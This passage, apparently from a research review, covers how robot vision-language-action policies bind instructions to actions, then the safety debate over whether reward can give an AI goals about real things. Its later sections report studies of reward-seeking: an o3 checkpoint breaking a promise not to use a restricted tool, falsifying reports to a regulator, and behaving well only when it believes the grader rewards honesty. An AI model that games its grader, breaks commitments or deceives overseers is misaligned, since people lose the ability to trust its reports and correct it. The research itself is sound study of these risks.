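The meaning of the instruction partly survived the rewording. Yin and Zhang compared the movement that each reworded instruction produced with the movements for all ten original instructions. Chance would pick the right task as the closest match 10% of the time, but it was the closest match 52% of the time for SmolVLA, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 94% for π0.5. They then gave VLA-Adapter a reworded instruction and, just before the last block of the movement network, replaced one set of features with those from the original wording. Success rose from 60% to 96%. The movement network had evidently learned to respond to features that depend on the exact phrase.

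The proposed remedy, re-binding, encodes the instruction with a separate text network that never receives the image, and trains a new movement network from scratch on these encodings. In VLA-Adapter, adding the text network while keeping the original instruction input barely raised success, to 47.3%. Re-binding therefore helped by changing how the words reach the movement network, not by encoding them better. But every test instruction described one of the ten trained tasks, so the results show that the policies tolerate new phrasing, not that they can combine known words into new tasks.

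### Demonstrations in which the words matter

If the demonstrations let a policy learn to choose its movements from the scene and ignore the instruction, the most direct remedy is to change the demonstrations. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *CAST*. They take a recording, such as one of a robot driving down a hallway, and use a vision-language model to generate an instruction for something else the robot could have done at a certain point, such as going to a door. The model also generates a matching simple command, such as "turn left". A second policy that follows only simple commands then generates the movement. As a result, the training data contains several instructions for the same view, each with its own movement.

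Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on how much the instruction ℓ and the movement a have in common once the view v is known. With c for the simple command, it is:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≥ H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v)

The first term measures how varied the commands are for a given view, and the second measures how uncertain the command remains once the instruction is known. The bound is zero if each view has only one command, and two bits if each view has four equally common commands, each identified by its instruction.

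They tested the resulting policy on a wheeled robot with 27 instructions in three places. It succeeded about twice as often as a policy trained without the added labels, a gain of 27 percentage points. On a robot arm, success also doubled when other objects lay on the table. Without other objects, the two policies did about equally well, as expected if the scene alone reveals the task. The added labels helped even though human judges found only about 70% of them correct.

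Chen and colleagues try to keep policies from choosing a movement from the instruction alone. They add demonstrations in which the instruction stays the same but the scene calls for a different movement, usually because the objects' positions are mirrored. They also train the policy on each demonstration together with its mirrored partner. Averaged over the four LIBERO sets, success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. Success with a new target in the instruction rose less, from 21% to 28%, and the added demonstrations included no such instructions.

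When Chen and colleagues quadrupled the number of demonstrations of the original kind, success with swapped objects hardly changed on three sets of tasks and fell on the fourth. They found the same on a real arm, where they trained each policy on 400 demonstrations. With all 400 in one layout, the policy picked up the right object and put it in the box in 3 of 40 trials with new positions. With 100 in each of four layouts, it succeeded in 30 of 40, and in 35 when training also paired the demonstrations.

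The scenes must also look different enough for the policy to tell which movement each one requires. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because the policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone and the image did not give it a clear enough cue.

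A few demonstrations of alternative tasks can weaken a policy's strong tendency to perform the task it mostly saw in a scene during training. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and up to two of each alternative task. The table shows their combined results for four alternative tasks on a real arm, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | Successes in 40 trials | Successes with guidance |
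|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Another approach is to get more from the existing demonstrations. LangForce, developed by Lian and colleagues, adds a training term that favours movements from which the network can infer the instruction better than it could from the image alone. In the simulator that looked different from the recordings, it raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. Xu and colleagues found a drawback on LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark Chen and colleagues also used. LangForce averaged 21% success when the instruction named a new target but 7% when objects had changed places, while π0.5 averaged 1% and 21% in the same two cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce makes the policy depend so much on the words that it neglects the layout.

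Their own method, APT, first trains the action expert to predict movements from images alone, then adds the instructions. The vision-language network stays frozen during the first stage, so the action expert cannot damage it while learning to move. The best version of APT averaged 28% with new targets and 27% with changed positions. The 1% figure for π0.5 is uncertain because Chen and colleagues measured 26% on new targets after correcting how the benchmark passes instructions to the policy.

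### Which combinations training has to cover

When instructions use many words, nobody can demonstrate every combination. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how few combinations would need to be demonstrated. Their simulated robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which gives 64 possible tasks. They trained the policies from scratch on top of a pretrained image network and gave them each part of the instruction as a separate code, so the policies had no earlier knowledge of words.

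Policies could fail on new tasks even when every object, container and button had appeared in training. With the total number of demonstrations held constant, a policy trained on four tasks succeeded on 0.8% of the others, one trained on eight tasks on 24%, and one trained on 16 on 82%. Success on a new task depended most on how many of its pairs had appeared in training. There are 16 pairs of object and container, 16 of object and button, and 16 of container and button, or 48 in all. Each task contains three pairs, so covering all 48 needs at least 16 tasks. Sixteen are enough if the objects, containers and buttons are each numbered from 0 to 3, and the button for each combination of object and container is the sum of their numbers, minus 4 if the sum is above 3.

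Policies trained on such a set of 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the other 48, compared with 78.6% for policies trained on all 64. This is an easier test than Hill and colleagues' red hat test, because every pair is familiar and only the combination of three is new. But in a simpler version with just objects and containers, policies also handled new pairs well after training on about half of the 16 pairs.

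Wang and colleagues then tested what a policy lacks when it fails. They trained one on four tasks in which each object always went with the same container and button. It did well on those four but succeeded on only 0.4% of the rest. After fine-tuning with a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, it succeeded on 54.7% of the tasks outside the original four, much more than a policy trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations. One demonstration is too little to teach a robot to grasp an object, so the policy must already have had the skills and lacked the link from instruction to skill. The fine-tuned policy had seen each task once, so this result is not zero-shot.

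Some pairs matter more than others. In another task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the policy had to use a word about the later step to place the first object correctly. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 while reducing the pairings of the first object with the second container from 12 to 4. The fewer pairings they included, the more often the policy put both objects into the same container. A policy that received only the part of the instruction for the current step could not learn the constraint, although that design had worked well with the independent buttons.

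Combining requirements can be difficult even for a model that does not have to move anything. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, recorded 85 situations with a real robot and gave descriptions of them to four language models, which had to name the right objects or order of actions. The strongest, GLM-5, was right on 99.4% of instructions with one requirement and 94.9% of those with two or three. Mistral-7B fell from 97.8% to 83.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 84.4% to 64.5%. Qwen was always right when an instruction excluded one object and also listed the objects to inspect, but only 5% of the time when it had to work out the list from two exclusions. All four models were also better at keeping their answer when only the wording changed than at changing it when the task changed.

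### What reward changes

Reinforcement learning can fine-tune a vision-language-action model after imitation learning. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on OpenVLA in a simulated task where an arm puts an object into a container. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it. They applied PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy, to a model already trained on 140 demonstrations. They compared the result with a policy trained by imitation on 16,000 demonstrations, the point at which adding more had stopped helping.

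Both policies did about equally well in familiar conditions, but the one trained with reward did 42.6% better with new objects and tables. Its advantage was largest when the object, container or arm started in a new position, or when the object moved partway through the task. The advantage was moderate for new objects, containers and phrasings, and there was none for changes in textures and image noise.

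Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy trained with reward did better in the middle category, which they call semantics, because trial and error taught it a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object, not because it understood words better. In one recorded example, the policy trained by imitation kept trying to grasp a new object that it was already holding, while the policy trained with reward lifted the object and finished the task. The imitation policy had found the right object but lacked the skill to handle it. Scenes with two objects to choose from appeared only among the new test tasks, so in training the robot apparently never had to use the instruction to decide which object to pick up. The policy trained with reward also did better in those scenes when the objects were new, but better grasping could explain this too.

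Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by training π0.5 further with PPO on the original LIBERO scenes and instructions, rewarding success. The policy's success on the training tasks rose from about 80% to 88%. Its average success stayed at 34% with swapped objects and 18% with new targets, and no individual score moved by more than four points. They used one random seed and a fairly short period of training, so the experiment does not rule out an effect from longer training.

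This result is expected from the two-table example, where a policy earns the same reward whether it goes by the scene or by the object's name. The ten Goal tasks require the policy to use the instruction, but a policy can still earn full reward by learning one movement for each instruction. When Chen and colleagues applied the same reward training to a policy that had first learned from mirrored scenes, it kept most of its advantage, succeeding 55% of the time on swapped objects.

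## What the results show about attaching reward to a concept

Further training with reward did not change how π0.5 chose between swapped objects. But the agents trained with reward in Hill and colleagues' 3D room went to red hats even though no earlier instruction had mentioned them. Both results are relevant to a dispute in AI safety over whether reward can give a system a goal about a particular thing in the world.

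### The dispute over what reward can do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a list in 2022 of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that there is no known way to use loss functions, sensory inputs or rewards to make a system's goals point to "latent events and objects and properties in the environment", meaning those the system has to infer from what it senses. He thinks current methods work, at best, for goals that are fairly shallow functions of sense data and reward. He allows that a goal could come to point at something in the environment by accident, as some human goals do.

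He considers this dangerous because a capable system could achieve such a goal without doing what its designers wanted. If the goal is for a webcam to show a tidy room, the system could tidy the room, but it could also tape a photograph of a tidy room over the lens. If the goal is reward, the equivalent of taping up the photograph is to seize whatever issues the reward and stop anyone from taking it back.

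Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replies that this misdescribes what reward does. In his view, reward changes the computations that produce the agent's actions rather than handing the agent a goal, and what the agent ends up pursuing depends on those changes. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may give it a treat the first time it lifts its front paws. Designers therefore need rewards that build the right aims, not a reward that would be safe to maximize. Turner also points out that nobody knows how to make a trained agent care about its sense data or its reward, so those goals need explaining as much as any other. He agrees that there is no known reliable way to give superintelligent agents values compatible with human ones.

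John Wentworth's *pointers problem* concerns what an AI's goal should refer to. People mostly value things in their own models of the world, such as a friend's happiness, which they never observe directly. An AI may model the world differently, so its designers would have to find the matching part of its model, if there is one.

### The argument from the experiments

Instruction-following agents look like an example in Turner's favour. The researchers who trained them were mostly studying language and generalization, so applying their results to this dispute is an inference that goes beyond what they set out to test. The argument would be:

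1. An agent told to find a red hat reaches it from many positions, so it acts on a category that stays the same while the image changes.
2. It does this for combinations of words that it never met in training, so it has not simply memorized a response to each phrase.
3. Reward produced this behaviour.
4. Reward can therefore attach an agent's goal to a concept that its designers chose.

The claim about viewpoints is true but rules out little. An agent's image of a hat changes with every step it takes, so the agent cannot be responding to one fixed pattern of pixels. But it could still be following a rule about images, such as "move towards the red patch with a brim", which works from most positions. Such rules handle colour especially easily. The yellow-line agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek seem to have found their target largely through a single colour channel. Yudkowsky could accept all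 of this and call "red hat" a fairly shallow function of the camera image.

The evidence on new combinations is stronger, at least for colours and shapes, though less so for "lift" and "not". But even perfect scores on new pairings would not settle the dispute, because "red" and "hat" combine just as well if they describe patches of an image as if they describe objects in a room.

Reward alone was apparently enough to teach the ten words used by Lin and colleagues, but the agents trained by Hermann and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues also needed prediction tasks or supplied answers. Even where reward was the only training signal, success depended on the choice of episodes and the structure of the network. Reward can therefore produce the binding when both are suitable.

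One agent whose goal happens to land on the right concept does not refute Yudkowsky, because he allows for accidents and claims that nobody has a method for achieving this. A counterexample needs designers who can choose the concept and predict the result. Hill and colleagues came close for colour and shape words, since they chose training pairs to teach those attributes and all the runs did well. Prediction was much harder when training did not settle which feature a word referred to. Agents favoured colour in some experiments, while Brown and Young's agents favoured shape.

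### Conditions that made the task easier

The simulator recorded what every object was, so the reward was never wrong, and the agents had no way to deceive the program that issued it. Human judges make mistakes, and a capable system could learn to exploit those mistakes. Suppose a camera system decides whether the agent has reached a red hat. In 2% of episodes the hat is out of reach, but the room contains a picture that the system misclassifies as a red hat. In those episodes, an agent that pursues red hats gets a reward of 0, and an agent that pursues whatever the system classifies as a red hat gets 1. The second agent averages 0.02 more reward per episode, so training favours it.

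Supporters of the argument can reply that this is a problem with the source of the reward, which Yudkowsky lists separately. A correct reward might still fail to produce the intended goal, as it did for agents that ran to the end of a CoinRun level instead of to the coin, so it is useful to know when one succeeds. But success in the simulator doesn't show how to obtain a correct reward for something that no program can check.

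Another objection is that the goal comes with each instruction and may not be the agent's own. An agent told to find a red ball in one episode and a blue hat in the next has no lasting interest in red balls. Training has given it a general tendency to pursue whatever the instruction names. Designers may want this tendency in a system that people intend to keep directing.

The difference matters for Turner's position because part of his optimism depends on lasting aims. He argues that an AI that came to care about producing bananas early in training would have a reason to steer its later training so that it kept producing them. An agent that only follows its current instruction has no such reason. Agents with fixed goals provide better evidence about lasting aims. Brown and Young's agents kept some of their preference for an earlier goal after training on a new one, but these were also the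 agents whose reward had left open whether to choose by colour or by shape.

The concepts were also simple and visible. A network can compute "red" from a few pixels, but no similar visual feature shows whether a person has given informed consent. Pretraining may help, because a network trained on large amounts of text and images already represents many abstract concepts, and reward would only need to select one. But pretraining is not always enough. The robot policies used vision-language networks that had already learned to connect names with objects, yet after robot training they often chose objects by their position.

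Finally, most of these experiments used only a few random seeds. If all five runs in a condition succeed, the true failure rate could still be high. Even if each run had a 45% chance of failing, all five would succeed about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. A developer who trains one large system sees the result of only one run. Repeating a small experiment hundreds of times, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did, can give a usable estimate of the failure rate, but only for that experiment.

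### An experiment to separate the ball, its appearance and the reward

A more basic difficulty is that the agents' training never separated the red ball from the sight of a red ball or from the reward for reaching it. In Hill and colleagues' "find" task, the agent earned the reward by looking steadily at the object from close by. Lifting and placing required a change in the room, but the agent also saw that change and received a reward for it.

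León and colleagues' misleading instructions came closest to separating pursuit of the named object from pursuit of reward, since agents that followed them went to a penalized object. But the agents could not have known that the named object no longer brought reward. An agent that pursued reward, and had learned that the named object brings it, would also have gone to the penalized object.

A cleaner experiment could start with an agent that has learned to touch named objects in a 3D room. The room would also contain a screen that can show pictures of objects, a panel that can give reward when the agent presses it, and a lamp. Only the panel gives reward when the lamp is blue, and nothing does when the lamp is white.

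The agent would need to learn these rules without earning reward from the panel, because earning it would train the agent to seek reward. It could learn them by predicting the rewards in recordings of another agent, much as Hermann and colleagues' agents learned to predict upcoming rewards. The experimenters would check these predictions, freeze the network's weights, and give the agent the instruction "reach the red ball" in two tests.

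In the hidden-ball test, the lamp is white. The agent sees a red ball roll into a dark alcove, where it can touch the ball but not see it, while the screen on the other side of the room shows a red ball. In the panel test, the lamp is blue, and the agent can go to a red ball in plain view or to the panel.

| What the agent pursues | Hidden-ball test | Panel test |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the red ball | Goes to the alcove | Goes to the ball |
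| Seeing a red ball | Goes to the screen | Goes to the ball |
| Receiving reward | No consistent preference | Goes to the panel |

An agent that went to the alcove and then to the ball would be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, though only for a simple object and a correct reward. It would have given up both the sight of a ball and a reward it could predict. If this happened in nearly all of several hundred training runs, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

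An agent that went to the screen would fit Yudkowsky's description. Turner could reply that nothing in training had distinguished balls from pictures of balls, just as nothing had distinguished the colour of a "dax" from its shape. The next step would be to train the agent with pictures of other objects, give no reward for reaching them, and hold back pictures of red balls for the test. If the agent then ignored the picture of the red ball, it would have learned a distinction between objects and pictures that carries over to a new object.

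An agent that went to the panel would be pursuing reward, even though it had never earned any by pressing the panel. That would be evidence against the view that reward only shapes an agent's other aims.

Some of these results could also come from a lack of skill. An agent that forgets the ball once it is out of sight will go to the screen whatever its goal, so the experimenters would first have to show that it can fetch hidden objects when there is no picture. They would also have to show that it can tell a picture from a ball, for example by asking it to go to one or the other.

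Even a clear result could be disputed, because the agent's memory of the hidden ball also came through its camera. A harder test would offer the agent a switch that adds a red ball to its camera image. The agent would have a reason to use the switch if it pursued a certain kind of experience, but not if it pursued the ball itself.

### Reward-seeking in language models

Researchers can test the panel question on language models without a panel, by telling the models in text what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They note, as Turner does, that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all. Such a model behaves like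 a reward-seeking one as long as the grader rewards what the designers intended.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that described a grader's preferences. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, so the models could not copy the behaviour from them. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a model may disbelieve them or recognize that it is being tested.

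In preliminary experiments, documents about a single authority did not work. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it read that EU law preferred a certain style of code, it adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must endorse EU law. They therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a feature f and that users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is:

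gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users do not) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader does not)

If the first copy uses the feature in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users has a negative gap. For their main comparisons, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), because percentage points understate differences near 0% or 100%. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% is about as large as one from 50% to 92%.

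They applied this to saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations using neutral features, such as single or double quotation marks, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. Gaps between other pairs of authorities changed little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

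The method also worked for a moral choice. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not finish the work without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing and leaders who prefer honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
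|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a safety test in which the model expected such a grader would have made the late version look like an improvement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a similar change in a task where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

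To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had been trained to please. These models learned from examples instead of reward, but they bear on the wider dispute because "user" and "developer" are not visible features like "red". Training attached each model's behaviour to an abstract concept, presumably one it had already learned in pretraining.

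The o3 results are harder to fit into Turner's account. They show that ordinary training with reward can make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader, and that this dependence can grow without anyone intending it. They do not show that the model valued reward for its own sake, since the definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to protect some other aim.

It is unclear how general the trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model seek reward.

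### Whether variety helps or harms

Hill and colleagues found that seeing and practising a variety of things helps an agent bind words correctly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, seems to conflict with this. It presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

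A simpler model in *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. In each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about what will be rewarded or uses a skill specific to that environment. Each approach improves with use, and training makes the more successful one more common. Practice in one environment partly carries over to others. With a single environment, reasoning about reward becomes dominant only if it starts out more effective or improves faster. Adding environments favors whichever approach carries over better. If reasoning about reward is more effective on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, it becomes dominant with enough environments, even if it starts out very rare.

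The same mechanism can explain why variety helps binding, because variety reduces practice of rules that apply in only a few situations. Suppose that Hill and colleagues' 96 training pairs come up equally often. The agent then practises a memorized response to "red ball" in about 1% of episodes and a general response to "red" in about 8% (8 of the 96 pairs). Adding shapes while keeping the number of colours the same makes each phrase rarer but leaves "red" about as common.

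The two findings therefore do not conflict. The general rule an AI learns depends on what stays constant across training episodes and on what the AI can represent. In the 3D room, the meanings of the words stayed constant, and the agent received no information about the program that checked its success. A language model trained on thousands of different tasks faces a different standard of success in each, but every task has a grader, and the model has read about graders in pretraining.

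Variety in training can eliminate a colour-only rule because that rule sometimes loses reward, but a policy that correctly predicts what the grader rewards never loses reward in this way. When the grader is wrong, such a policy gets more reward than one that does what the designers intended. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that widening the range of training tasks, the usual remedy for a shortcut, may not remove reward-seeking.

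Variety also favours general strategies other than reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, carries over well between tasks. Following the user's intentions is another general strategy, and it earns as much reward as reward-seeking wherever the grader rewards what the user intended. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that do equally well in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting may help when the grader is flawed. The training prompt permits the unwanted behaviour, so a model that exploits the grader is not also learning to disobey. With such measures, a model that follows its designers' intentions may earn nearly as much reward as one that seeks it. Training would then leave the choice between the two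 aims as open as the choice between the colour and the shape of a "dax", and the outcome would depend on which aim the model learns more easily.
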